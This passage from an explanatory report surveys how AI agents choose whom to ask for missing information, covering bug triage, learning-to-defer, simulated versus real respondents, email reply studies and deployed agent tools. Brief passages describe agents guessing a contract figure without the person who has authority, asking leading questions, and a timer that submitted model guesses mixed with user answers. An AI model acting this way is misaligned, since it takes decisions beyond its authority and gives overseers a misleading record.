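2. It labels each report with the developer who dealt with it. The "assigned to" field is unreliable, because new reports go to a default address, so the researchers wrote rules for each project. In Firefox, for example, the label for a fixed bug is the author of the last approved patch (a proposed change to the code).
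3. It removes reports that it can't label, and those of developers with fewer than nine fixes in the last three months, who may have left or have too few examples to learn from.
4. It trains a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting texts into categories, with one category for each developer. The system then suggests a name for each new report, and a person makes the final choice.

The table shows how often the top suggestion was suitable.

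| Project | Test reports | Suitable suggestions | Developers counted as suitable, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 170 | 57% | 10 |
| Firefox | 22 | 64% | 30 |
| gcc | 194 | 6% | 12 |

The first two results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers counted people as suitable if they had previously changed the same part of the program. For Firefox, an average of 30 people qualified, while the system had only 26 active developers to choose from. The system did badly on gcc partly because one developer had handled 1,394 reports and the next most active only 160, so it heavily favored the first. A company where the purchasing manager has answered most past questions would have the same problem.

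The method also needs a lot of data. Accuracy on Eclipse stopped improving at about 60 reports per developer, and few company lawyers will have answered 60 tickets about liability caps. Combining prediction with a simple lookup helped on Eclipse. When Anvik and colleagues sorted its reports by component and trained a separate system for each, 86% of the top suggestions were suitable. This did not help on Firefox or gcc, where developers kept less closely to particular components.

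Choosing the right person is still hard for language models. In *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, Kiashemshaki, Khosravani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model and restricted its output to a list of known developers. On Eclipse's Java tools, its first suggestion was right 15.6% of the time, and the right developer was among its first ten 47.5% of the time. On Mozilla, the wider project that includes Firefox, the figures were 1.3% and 75.3%. These results measure exact matches, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. A list of ten names is only useful to a person who can choose from it, because an agent that wrote to all ten would bother nine people needlessly.

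*TianoForge* (2026) uses one language-model workflow to detect invalid and duplicate bug reports, set priorities and assign developers. Only 37 of its 75 bugs have a known first assignee, a small set for judging the assignments. The first assignee is also a doubtful standard for a correct assignment, since that person may have passed the report on.

If the sales representative has answered twenty questions about old contracts and counsel has answered two, prediction would probably choose the representative for the liability cap, even though counsel has authority over it. Firefox had a similar split between knowledge and authority. Only a select group could add code to the program, so people who wrote approved patches often had to ask someone in that group to add their work. Anvik and colleagues wanted to find expertise, so they used the patch's author as the label. A company that wants to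 find authority should use the approver, which requires records of who made each decision as well as who supplied the facts.

*Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) proposes that agents consider project policies and workload as well as past assignments. Agents could use those policies to take authority into account, if someone has written them down.

### When the first choice is wrong

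People often choose the wrong recipient too. Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann (2009), in *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs*, studied about 450,000 reports from Eclipse and Mozilla. Among reports that developers received and later verified, 44% in Eclipse and 37% in Mozilla were reassigned at least once. Each reassignment took 50 days on average.

Some transfers are useful. The median Vista report changed hands twice, and Guo and Zimmermann found that the most common reason was the search for the underlying cause. For example, a program might crash when someone clicks a button because of a fault several layers below it. The button's owner can rule out their own code and suggest where to look next. An agent should keep each recipient's findings in the ticket so that the next person doesn't have to start again.

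Jeong and colleagues used past transfers of bug reports to shorten the search for the right developer. Suppose a report went from developer A to B to C to D, who fixed the bug. Their preferred model links A, B and C each directly to D. It calculates how often each developer's transferred reports ended up with each fixer. If C passed on three reports, and D fixed two while E fixed one, the model estimates a 67% chance that C's next transfer should go to D. In tests on past reports, this approach cut the number of transfers by up to 72% and raised the accuracy of automatic assignment by up to 23 percentage points.

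Transfer records also go out of date. When the researchers showed their graphs to Eclipse's developers, Oberhuber (2009) replied on the mailing list, in *Bug Tossing Graphs*, that some of the people in the graphs had retired. Many of the apparent referrals might have been retiring developers handing over all their reports on one day. A model could mistake such a handover for evidence about who knows what.

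Referring bug reports works partly because a developer who can't fix the fault has to pass it on. The sales representative, however, can reply "£250,000" even if the decision is counsel's, and the agent would have no reason to look further. If the representative refers the question instead, the model would learn from a few such transfers to send similar tickets straight to counsel. The agent should therefore use the ticket to ask recipients whether the decision is theirs before asking for a figure.

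### Learning how reliable each person is

In learning to defer, a model learns both to do a task and to recognise when someone else would do it better. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extended the method from one expert to several. For each case, the system either answers or hands it to one expert. The system loses 1 point if whoever answers is wrong and nothing otherwise.

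A neural network can't learn directly from a loss that jumps between 0 and 1, so researchers train it on a smoother substitute. In one of the substitutes that Verma and colleagues studied, the possible answers and the experts all compete for the same total probability. An expert's estimated reliability can then exceed 100%, and an error in one expert's estimate can spread to the others. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, avoid this by estimating each expert's reliability separately:

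loss = −log p(y) − (λ/J) × Σ [ tⱼ log uⱼ + (1 − tⱼ) log(1 − uⱼ) ]

Here p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so the first term trains it on the task. The sum covers all J experts. For expert j, uⱼ is the model's estimate of the chance that the expert will be right, and tⱼ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The weight λ sets how much the experts count in training. If the model gives an expert a 90% chance of being right, the loss for that expert, before weighting, is about 0.1 if the expert was right and 2.3 if not. After training, the system answers by itself if its confidence in its best answer is at least as high as its estimate for every expert. Otherwise, it chooses the expert with the highest estimate.

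The researchers tested this on small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories. The model alone was right 89% of the time, and the combined system 96.2%. Systems trained with five other losses scored between 94.6% and 96.0%, so most of the gain came from asking people rather than from the choice of loss. The test also provides little evidence about learning individual strengths, because each "expert" was a numbered slot that different people filled for different photographs. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) divided the same human answers into three groups and added errors so that each group was good at different categories. Its method sent photographs to the more suitable groups, but the differences in expertise were artificial.

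Some routing methods can overlook a specialist like counsel, who receives few tickets. An older method rewards only the expert it currently ranks highest among those who were right, and lowers the others' scores. In a synthetic test by Montreuil and colleagues, it never chose a rare specialist when a rival was also right. Their own method chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

The more basic reason learning to defer fails on the liability cap is that it needs a correct answer to learn from. Suppose the company uses the caps in its signed contracts as the correct answers. If counsel keeps the cap unchanged four years in five, and the sales representative remembers the old figure perfectly, the representative is right 80% of the time and counsel 100%. Montreuil and colleagues also allow a penalty for consulting each expert. With a penalty of 0.30 for counsel and 0.05 for the representative,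 the representative scores 0.75 and counsel 0.70, so the agent would ask the representative. If the agent found last year's contract, it could score 0.80 by copying the figure and asking nobody.

As with the ranking by value, the agent has to apply the authority rule first, and it should use estimates of reliability only to rank the people who remain. When the missing information is a fact, the agent can consider anyone who is allowed to see the question.

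### Too many questions for the best person

If one person is more accurate than everyone else on every case, plain learning to defer sends that person all the work. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão et al., 2024) adds a limit on how many cases each person can take. The system estimates each person's chance of being right on each case, then a solver assigns a whole batch at once.

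Suppose two tickets arrive, and counsel and a deputy can each answer either ticket but have time for only one. Counsel would be right 95% of the time on the first ticket and 90% on the second. The deputy would be right 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. Giving counsel the second ticket and the deputy the first yields 1.80 correct answers on average, compared with 1.55 the other way round, even though counsel is more accurate on the first ticket than on the second.

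Alves and colleagues tested the system on simulated bank account applications with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. Training requires only one person's past decision on each case, whereas earlier methods required every expert's decision on every case, which offices rarely have. Managers can change the limits on analysts' workloads each day without retraining the system, for example when someone is on holiday.

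A workload limit must not move a decision to someone without authority just because they are available. If only counsel may set the cap, the solver can't assign that decision to anyone else, but it can reserve counsel's time for such tickets by sending other legal questions to the deputy. Adding a penalty for each consultation also reduces the load. When Montreuil and colleagues increased the penalty in steps, the share of cases that the model handled alone rose from 77% to 94%.

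Overwork can also make a reliable person less reliable. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The paper's method therefore bases each choice partly on whether the expert's recent answers were right. On three tasks, each with a simulated expert, it beat a version that ignored time. However, it can learn only from cases that it sent to the expert and that someone later checked, and nobody routinely checks whether counsel chose the right cap. The agent can't give counsel's decision to someone less tired, but it can hold a non-urgent ticket until the next morning.

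### Questions that reveal confidential facts

A ticket can contain confidential details, but none of these methods accounts for the risk of disclosing them when choosing who should answer. A learning-to-defer system passes the whole case to the expert it selects, and in an open bug tracker anyone with an account can comment on a report. Verma and colleagues suggest consulting several experts at once when extra messages add almost no burden. That may be reasonable for classifying galaxies, but not for questions that would disclose confidential contract terms.

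Looking up the owner in a register reveals nothing to other employees, which is another reason to try it first. If the register has no answer, the agent can split the ticket into two messages. The first asks, "Do you approve liability terms in supplier contracts?" The second gives the contract's value and the possible caps, and is sent only after someone with that authority confirms it. This adds a delay, so it makes most sense when the details are sensitive and the agent is unsure who the owner is. Referrals need the same care, because a person who can suggest the next recipient may not be allowed to see the full ticket.

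Learned methods create a privacy problem because they need records of how often each employee is right. A company that uses these methods has to decide who can see the records and whether managers may use them to judge staff.

### Learning whether, what and whom to ask

The methods above only choose whom to ask. AgentAsk, by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), also learns to write the question, although it works only between AI agents. It is a small model that reads each message in which one agent passes work to another. It decides whether to ask a question, whether to ask the sender or the receiver, and what to say.

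The researchers began with 824 records of agents working together and sorted the errors into four types. In 37% of cases, the message contained a wrong result. In 29%, it left something out, in 27% the agents used a name or reference differently, and in 7% the work went to an agent that lacked the skill for it. A stronger model then labelled each handover with the type of problem, the agent to ask and a suitable question. AgentAsk first learned to imitate these labels.

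AgentAsk was then trained with reinforcement learning. A question earns 1 point if it settles the problem and loses 1 point if AgentAsk has to ask again. Other rewards discourage frequent questions, keep the format tidy and credit the final result. Rewarding only the final result helped little. On a set of programming tasks, the agents scored 79.0% without AgentAsk, 79.7% when it was trained with only the final-result reward, and 83.6% when it was trained with all the rewards.

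Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. A version using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised average scores by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Using GPT-5 to ask the questions raised them by 4.4 to 4.7 points but took longer and cost more. The gain of up to 4.69% reported for AgentAsk in the abstract matches GPT-5's best average, not the Qwen version's. The abstract also gives the added delay as below 10%, but it reaches 19% in the detailed results.

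AgentAsk chooses between only two agents, so it can't send a question to a third one that neither has contacted. This may partly explain why a single question settled 83% of the problems with missing information but only 50% of those where an agent lacked the necessary skill. The reinforcement stage also has no separate reward for asking the right agent.

The reward could train AgentAsk to ask the wrong person about the liability cap, since counsel is not among the agents it can ask. Suppose a sales agent passes the contract to a drafting agent with the note "cap as last year". AgentAsk asks the sales agent for the figure, is told £250,000, and is rewarded because no further question seems necessary.

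None of these research groups trained and tested a language model that finds missing information, writes a question about it and picks the human responsible for answering. Such a system may exist elsewhere. The bug-assignment systems choose real people, but they start from a report that somebody else has written. Learning-to-defer systems choose among experts for tasks such as labelling photographs, but they don't write questions. CoworkerBench tests the whole sequence in an office setting, but its colleagues are simulated and it does not train the agents. In Incognita, agents had more trouble getting participants to take useful action than finding them, so a better method for choosing people would solve only part of the problem. To train a model on the whole sequence, a company would need records of complete tickets, including what information was originally missing, each person who received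 the question, and who had the authority to close it.

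## Evidence from real people: replies, delays and professional practice

Most respondents in the tests and training experiments so far were language models, which read every message and reply immediately. A real colleague may send a partial answer, take a week, or never reply. Researchers have studied how people respond by having them answer in place of the simulated user and by sending email requests under controlled conditions. Hospitals, builders and engineers have also long sent written questions to a responsible person, but much of what they know is in rules and records rather than experiments.

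### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles requests to an airline and a shop. They also ran the same GPT-5.2 agent on the same 165 tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

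The simulated customers mostly made the job easier by volunteering information. A person might open by asking for help with a return and giving a first name, while a simulated customer often supplied a full name, an email address, an order number and a date at once. People also sent short messages more often (29% of their messages, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's).

Simulated users don't all err in the same direction, though. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate people than with real people, apparently because those models were bad at following their assigned roles. When the researchers tried to make GPT-5 mini act more like a person by giving it a prompt based on how people had behaved, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

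The 14-point gap in success rates depends on an automatic check of the database, and customers often disagreed with it. They rated 71% of the runs that failed the check as successful, and a third of the runs that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check was the same for real and simulated customers, so the comparison is still fair, but the gap may differ from what customers would notice.

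These results are a reason to discount scores from tests where the respondent writes freely, as in *PersonaCUABench*. They apply less to HiL-Bench, whose respondent gives one exact answer or none and so can't volunteer extra information. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the agents still rank the same.

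### Planning tasks where a solver values each fact

*From Questions to Decisions* introduces Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks designed to test whether an agent asks for the facts that matter. Each task gives the agent a goal and records that are incomplete or out of date. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows what has changed today.

In one task, the agent plans the shortest routes for two vehicles that take passengers door to door. The records say that vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but the operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. The researchers call such a look-alike fact a twin. An agent that asks about everything will learn both facts, while one that thinks about its plan should ask about vehicle 1 first.

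A solver (a program that finds the best plan) computes how much each fact matters. It first gives every possible plan a loss. The best plan has a loss of 0, a plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1, and any other plan loses the fraction by which it falls short of the best. The value of a fact is then

value = min over plans x of max { loss of x if the fact is false, loss of x if the fact is true }

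This is the loss that the safest plan could still cause if the agent doesn't ask. For vehicle 1, it is 0.353. Without asking, the agent can send the vehicle home early just in case, which makes the routes 35% longer than necessary if the old return time still holds, or it can trust the records and risk a plan that fails. This calculation considers only the worst case, so unlike Howard's, it doesn't need a probability that the return time has changed.

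A fact can lower a company's profit without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the fact has a value of zero. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe, so the agent should ask about it.

The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. Once the agent has all the other hidden facts in the vehicle task, the return time of vehicle 1 is worth only 0.007. A 25-minute limit on each ride is worth nothing by itself, but 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts. A rule that values one question at a time would therefore give no value to asking about the ride limit at the start.

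### What people left out of their replies

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. Each person had notes listing the hidden facts and could see whether a proposed plan would work. They answered in their own words and could reject a plan, up to the limit of three attempts.

When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies said or hinted that it was wrong without giving the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator left out the fact in 7% of such replies. People's replies were about 30% shorter on average.

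The instructions may have contributed to the omissions. The researchers asked participants to answer only questions about a specific object, such as one vehicle, so that an agent couldn't collect every fact by asking "any other constraints?" A proposed plan isn't such a question, so some participants may have thought they shouldn't volunteer the fact. But the simulated operator had the same rule, so people either applied it more strictly or wrote less.

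The omissions did less damage than one might expect. After revisions, 7.6% of the plans made with people still couldn't be carried out, compared with 6.1% of those made with the simulated operator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rejection was a sign that something was wrong, and the agent could then ask again. People also helped the agent make better first plans, 33% of which couldn't be carried out, compared with 48% with the simulated operator. So a respondent can be more helpful before a mistake even if they volunteer less after it.

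An office agent should therefore follow up when someone replies "that won't work." If counsel rejects a liability cap of £250,000 without naming another figure, the agent has learned that its guess was wrong but still doesn't know what cap would be acceptable. It should keep the ticket open and ask which figure or wording counsel would accept.

The participants were sitting at the screen with the facts in front of them, so the study can't show how long people take to reply or whether they know the answer. The participants also didn't have to decide anything, whereas counsel does.

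### Do models ask about the facts that matter?

To test more models, the researchers built a second simulated operator that imitates the participants. It reacts to messages in each of the ways people did, at the same rates, and it left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies to wrong plans. Across 11 measures of replies, it was about twice as close to people as the ordinary simulated operator. That comparison included some of the people whose replies the researchers had used to build it, so it probably makes the new operator look somewhat closer to people than it is.

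Four models then attempted all 43 tasks. The last two columns show the share of facts each model had learned before it submitted its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Last plan unworkable | Facts that mattered | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
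| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had every fact at the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were unworkable, so missing information caused most of the failures. The models were only slightly more likely to learn a fact that mattered than its twin, and this difference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

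Much of the difference between models is lost when only their final plans are compared. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet rejections alone cut its share of unworkable plans from 98% to 58%. Relying on rejections is a poor way to find a gap in a contract, because the supplier may have signed the first version before anyone rejects it.

Ask2Decide bans open questions, which makes it harder than real office work in one respect. A dispatcher asked "has anything changed today?" would probably mention the vehicle that has to be back early. An agent that asked about every vehicle would do well on the test but be tiresome to work with. An open question would help an agent learn both the facts that matter and those that don't, so the small preference for facts that matter is more informative than the failure rates.

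### One recipient or many

All of these respondents were waiting for the agent's questions. In an office, the agent first has to get someone to reply, and a message to a whole team may go unanswered because each member assumes someone else will answer.

In 2002, Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam emailed 240 people at the Technion, a university in Israel, in the name of a fictitious student, asking whether the university had a biology faculty. According to The Tribune's *E-mail individually for better response* (2002), half of those who saw four other names in the address line did not reply, compared with 36% of sole recipients. Sole recipients also sent more helpful replies.

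In *Electronic Helping Behavior*, Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) varied the number of people who appeared to receive a request for help. They emailed 400 graduate students, posing as a fellow student who couldn't find the library's website, and invented the other names on each email. The last column below is a calculation rather than a result from the experiment. It gives the chance of at least one reply if everyone on a real list replied independently at the observed rate.

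| People on the email | Share who replied | Chance of at least one reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 33% | 55% |
| 15 | 14% | 90% |
| 50 | 14% | over 99% |

Each person was much less likely to reply when the list was long, but the sender was more likely to hear from somebody. Writing to 15 people is therefore effective when anyone in the department could supply the fact, though it interrupts all 15. For the liability cap, only counsel's reply counts. If counsel behaved like these students, sending the question to a list of 15 would cut the chance that counsel replies from 38% to 14%, and the agent might well receive last year's figure from the sales representative in the meantime.

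Among the 99 students who replied, those on long lists were as helpful as the others. This differs from Barron and Yechiam's result, so there is only weak evidence that a named request gets better answers rather than just more of them.

The effect also seems to depend on the request. Blair and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment that used the same four group sizes but asked people to fill in a survey. Group size made no difference, perhaps because people assume a survey goes to many recipients even when they see only their own name.

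Using someone's name may matter more than how many people receive the message. Fatkin and Lansdown (2017), in *[Insert name here]*, had 176 students send a Facebook message to one, three, six or nine friends, asking them to complete a ten-minute survey. Group size had no significant effect overall. Of the friends greeted by name, 23% completed the survey, compared with 12% of those greeted with "Hi" or "Hi all". Without names, the rate fell from 18–19% when the message went to one or three friends to 6–8% when it went to six or nine, while with names it stayed between 20% and 28%. However, a direct test found no interaction between names and group size, so the drop appearing only without names may be chance.

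Blair and colleagues also describe an older study of 400 internet chat rooms that found a similar effect. Help took longer to arrive in busier rooms, but the delay almost disappeared when the person asking addressed someone by name. If the agent has to copy the purchasing manager into a ticket, it should still open with counsel's name and say that the decision is counsel's.

### Adding one name at Meta

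The email experiments tested requests for favours, mostly to strangers, and nobody's job depended on replying. The best evidence from ordinary work comes from Meta, which owns Facebook. Engineers there must have colleagues review their software changes, and they can send a change to a whole team without choosing a reviewer.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment in which Meta randomly split 12,500 engineers into two equal groups. In one group, code changes addressed only to a team went out as usual. In the other, the software also assigned one person, chosen at random from the three reviewers that a prediction system ranked highest. Assigning a person reduced the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%.

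Reviewers spent about as long on each change as before, so they didn't seem to be rushing. One engineer worried that the new assignments would take time away from other reviews, but reviews of changes that already had a named reviewer did not slow down. Meta then adopted the system for all changes addressed only to a team.

Because the system chose at random among three plausible reviewers, naming somebody evidently helps even when the choice is imperfect. But every reviewer could do the work, so the result doesn't suggest that an agent should pick a name at random for a decision that only one person may make. The team also stayed on the request, so the experiment compared a team alone with a team plus one named person. It didn't test naming one person without the team.

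Meta tried a second change with 28,000 engineers, moving busy reviewers down the list of suggestions, as the workload limits in learning to defer would. The person at the top of the list then had an 18% lower recent review load, but reviews got no faster. Engineers chose the top suggestion 20% of the time instead of 30%, because they skipped people who were free but unsuited to the review. If an agent automatically wrote to the first person on such a list, nobody would be there to skip unsuitable reviewers.

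### Open items in engineering and construction

Engineers often have to start work before they know every value, so they need a way to mark the missing ones. Under a 1998 IEEE rule, every "to be determined" entry should list who will resolve it and by when. NASA advises its engineers to keep such entries to a minimum and, where possible, to give a best estimate marked "to be resolved", with the reasoning behind it.

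NASA's version is a flagged assumption. This suits the payment term in the packaging contract better than the liability cap, because anyone who overlooks the flag may mistake a plausible cap figure for a decision.

In its software guidance, NASA also treats more than ten unresolved entries in a requirements document as a warning sign that the project isn't ready. An agent could use a similar limit. If it finds a dozen material gaps in a request, telling the purchasing manager that the request needs more thought would be better than sending a dozen tickets. The right limit for a contract is probably different, since ten is a rule of thumb for software specifications.

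In construction, a builder who finds that two drawings conflict, or that one lacks a dimension, sends the architect or engineer a written request for information. The builder may have a good idea of what would work, but the designer is responsible for the design. As with the ticket about the liability cap, knowing a likely answer doesn't give someone the authority to decide.

### Questions to the responsible clinician

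Hospitals have a similar procedure for medical records. When a documentation specialist finds a gap in a patient's notes, they send the treating clinician a written query, for example about how severe a condition was. The answer affects the record and the bill.

Professional rules forbid leading queries, which steer the clinician towards a particular answer. The hospital has a stake in the reply because some diagnoses bring in more money than others. An agent trying to finish its task has a similar but milder conflict of interest. If it asks "Can we use £250,000 again?", counsel could easily approve without thinking, and the agent could then close the ticket. An open question, like the one in the earlier ticket, makes a careless approval less likely.

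*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that writes such queries itself. The system drafts a note from a recording of the visit, asks a question, updates the draft, and repeats until it reaches a limit or stops on its own. Questions can have at most 20 words and answers at most five.

The researchers first used a language model to sort the reasons why facts were missing from drafts of 3,000 real visits to American clinics. About 47% of the missing facts were ones that a clinician could supply in a short answer, such as what they saw during an examination but never said aloud. Another 33% were in the patient's existing records, and 15% were in the recording but the system had left them out of the draft. So for nearly half of the gaps, the system had no reason to interrupt anyone, because it could find the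 fact by checking the records or reading the transcript more carefully.

The table shows the results at each limit. Completeness is the share of facts in the reference note that also appear in the system's note. The middle column uses public conversations from which the researchers removed explicit details, for instance by replacing a drug and dose with "same as last time". The score for diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing, combines how many of the correct codes the system found with how many of its codes were correct.

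| Questions allowed | Completeness, real visits | Completeness, details made vague | Diagnosis codes, real visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 67.7% | 31.4 |
| 1 | 48.2% | 70.5% | 38.7 |
| 3 | 48.7% | 73.6% | 43.0 |
| 5 | 48.8% | 74.0% | 44.3 |

On real visits, the questions hardly improved the notes, and most of the gain came from the first question. One reason is that the system seldom asked as many questions as it was allowed. It asked 9,088 questions about notes across the three limits, or about one per visit, even though many facts were still missing. Another reason is that each recovered fact adds only 1 to 5 points. Questions helped much more with diagnosis codes, where a single answer can change the score by about 10 points.

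About 9% of the questions made the result worse. In 40% of those cases, the answer contained nothing new but the system rewrote the draft anyway. In 39%, the system had asked for something already settled, and the rewrite introduced an error. An agent can avoid the first mistake by leaving the draft unchanged when a reply adds nothing, such as when counsel writes "no change to clause 11".

The clinician in these tests was a language model with access to the correct answers. A real clinician might be busy, have forgotten the visit, or agree with whatever a leading question suggested. Leading questions can't sway a model that already has the right answer, so these tests can't show whether the system's questions would meet the rule that human specialists follow.

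Cohen and colleagues also mention older tools that use hand-written rules to prompt clinicians while they are writing. These tools cut later queries by 50–60%. They may save clinicians less time than that, since the prompts also take time to deal with, but clinicians answer while the patient is fresh in their mind. An agent could similarly ask the purchasing manager for the delivery date when the request arrives.

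### When to send a reminder and how much to ask

Email records give a rough idea of how long an agent should wait for a reply. In a very large study of Yahoo Mail users, described in Scientific American, more than 90% of replies came within a day, and the most common reply length was five words. The 90% figure covers only messages that somebody answered, so it doesn't measure how likely a reply is. But it does show that an agent has less reason to expect a reply after a day without one.

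The colleague from the theory section has a 60% chance of replying. If 90% of such replies come within a day, then after a day with no reply, the chance that one will still come is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.40), or about 13%. The agent should then send a reminder or, if it needs only a fact, try someone else.

A question that needs thought will take longer to answer than a typical email, as bug reports do, so one deadline can't suit every ticket. A company can instead record how long each kind of question takes to answer and set the reminder for just after most replies have usually arrived.

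People also seem to reply less when a message asks for too much. Fortune (2016) reports data from the email software company Boomerang showing that messages with one to three questions were 50% more likely to get a reply than messages with none, and that messages with three were 20% more likely to get one than messages with eight or more. The Yahoo study found that replies to emails with attachments took twice as long. These findings suggest that a ticket should ask for no more than a few decisions at a time and include the text of the relevant clause instead of attaching the contract.

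Neither set of records proves that shortening a message speeds up the reply. Emails with eight questions or an attachment probably concern harder matters, which would take longer to answer however the email was written. Meta's experiment avoids this problem because Meta chose at random which changes got a named reviewer.

All of these requests also came from people, or from software acting for a colleague. People might ignore an AI agent more readily than a fellow student, or answer it sooner because their employer expects them to. A company that already uses agents could use Meta's method to find out. It could randomly vary whether a ticket is addressed to one person or a team, how many questions it contains and when the reminder is sent, then measure how often the reply supplies the missing information.

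## Tickets and questions in deployed agent systems

Several companies sell agents that can stop work and ask a person for missing information. In most of these products, either the model decides to ask and the question goes to a fixed recipient, or a designer chooses both the question and the recipient in advance. The model rarely has to work out whom to ask.

### Following one question through Claude Code

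Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software, and developers can build other agents on the same foundations. These agents ask questions with a tool called AskUserQuestion. Suppose a company has built its contract agent this way, and the agent needs the delivery date. In its developer guide, Anthropic describes the steps:

1. The model calls the tool and supplies the question and some possible answers. One call can hold up to four questions, each with two to four options.
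2. The company's application receives the call, and the agent pauses.
3. The application shows the purchasing manager the question, for example as a web form. It can add an "Other" box for a date the model didn't suggest.
4. The application returns the manager's answer, and the model carries on from where it stopped.

The application can wait indefinitely for a reply. If the manager might take days, it can save the session, shut down the program and resume later. An agent that sends tickets needs this ability, because few companies would keep a program running while counsel considers a liability cap.

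The tool has no field for a recipient. The application normally shows the question to the user, though a developer could have it forward some questions to counsel. Anthropic also lets developers write their own tools, including ones that connect to a company's ticketing system. Either way, the developer has to supply the staff directory and the rules about who decides what.

For larger jobs, Claude Code can start subagents, which are helper agents that each do part of the work, but they can't use AskUserQuestion. A subagent that finds the liability clause blank has to report this to the main agent, and that information could be lost, as details were when agents handed work to each other in EntCollabBench.

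Claude Code also pauses for permission before certain actions, such as deleting files. The software's rules trigger these pauses, so they don't depend on the model's uncertainty. A company could require permission before the agent sends a contract to a supplier, but the person approving it would still have to spot a guessed liability cap among the other clauses.

### What happens when nobody answers

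For a brief period in mid-2026, Claude Code continued without the user if a question went unanswered for too long. According to nocode.tech, if a user answered only some of a set of questions and then walked away, Claude Code submitted those answers along with the model's guesses for the rest. The release notes had not mentioned the timer. Permission requests were exempt, but many teams had turned those off to let the agent work alone, so questions were their only remaining chance to step in.

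In July, Anthropic turned the timer off by default but let users switch it on, and some do. Tsukuboshi (2026) points out in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code* that if someone steps away while a question is on the screen, work stops until they return. Cursor, a competing coding tool, had a similar problem with its own timer. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a broken state* (2026) asks for a way to make the agent wait however long the reply takes.

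Both groups of users have a point, because an agent can choose the letterhead without an answer but not the liability cap. A single timer would treat both questions the same way, so each ticket states what the agent will do if no one replies. The agent should also record any guess as its own. If a guess comes back in the same form as a person's answers, someone reading the record later may think the person chose it.

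### Forms that outside tools send

The Model Context Protocol is a shared standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In this standard, an elicitation is a request for information from the user. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) explains that the request comes from a server, the program that provides the tool, and reaches the user through the client, the application they are working in. A booking tool could use this to ask for a traveller's date of birth, even if the model hadn't noticed the date was missing.

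The server sends a message and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the expected answer. For the delivery date, the schema might require one field containing a date. An example schema in the Model Context Protocol has two required fields, a name and an email address. The application can turn the schema into a form and reject an answer in the wrong format before it reaches the tool.

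The user has three choices. In the documentation for AI SDK, a programming library that supports the standard, "accept" means the user supplied the information, "decline" means they chose not to, and "cancel" means they called off the whole operation. If the manager declines to give a date, the agent can leave the clause open and continue, but if the manager cancels, the agent should stop. None of the three covers a person who hasn't replied, so the software needs a rule for how long to wait.

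A schema checks the form of an answer but not its source. If the sales representative enters £250,000 in a field that requires an amount of money, the answer passes. The request also has no field for naming an owner. The Model Context Protocol lets developers present the question however they like, so a company could build an application that forwards it to counsel, but the standard doesn't help choose the recipient. To protect secrets, it forbids servers from using a form to ask for passwords or payment credentials. They must send the user to a separate web page instead.

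### Named reviewers in Microsoft Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents and automated workflows, comes closer to a ticket. Microsoft's *Request information from humans in the loop* describes a step that pauses a workflow and emails a form to named people. The designer writes the title and message, enters the recipients' addresses, and adds fields for text, numbers, dates, email addresses or yes/no answers. When someone submits the form, the workflow resumes and later steps can use the answers. In one of Microsoft's examples, a contract workflow asks legal counsel about specific clauses.

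A company could therefore send the question about the liability cap straight to Helen Marsh, who did not request the contract. But the person designing the workflow makes the difficult choices, because they have to know in advance that contracts often lack a cap and that counsel decides it. The form can't cover a gap that nobody expected, such as a supplier that trades through two companies.

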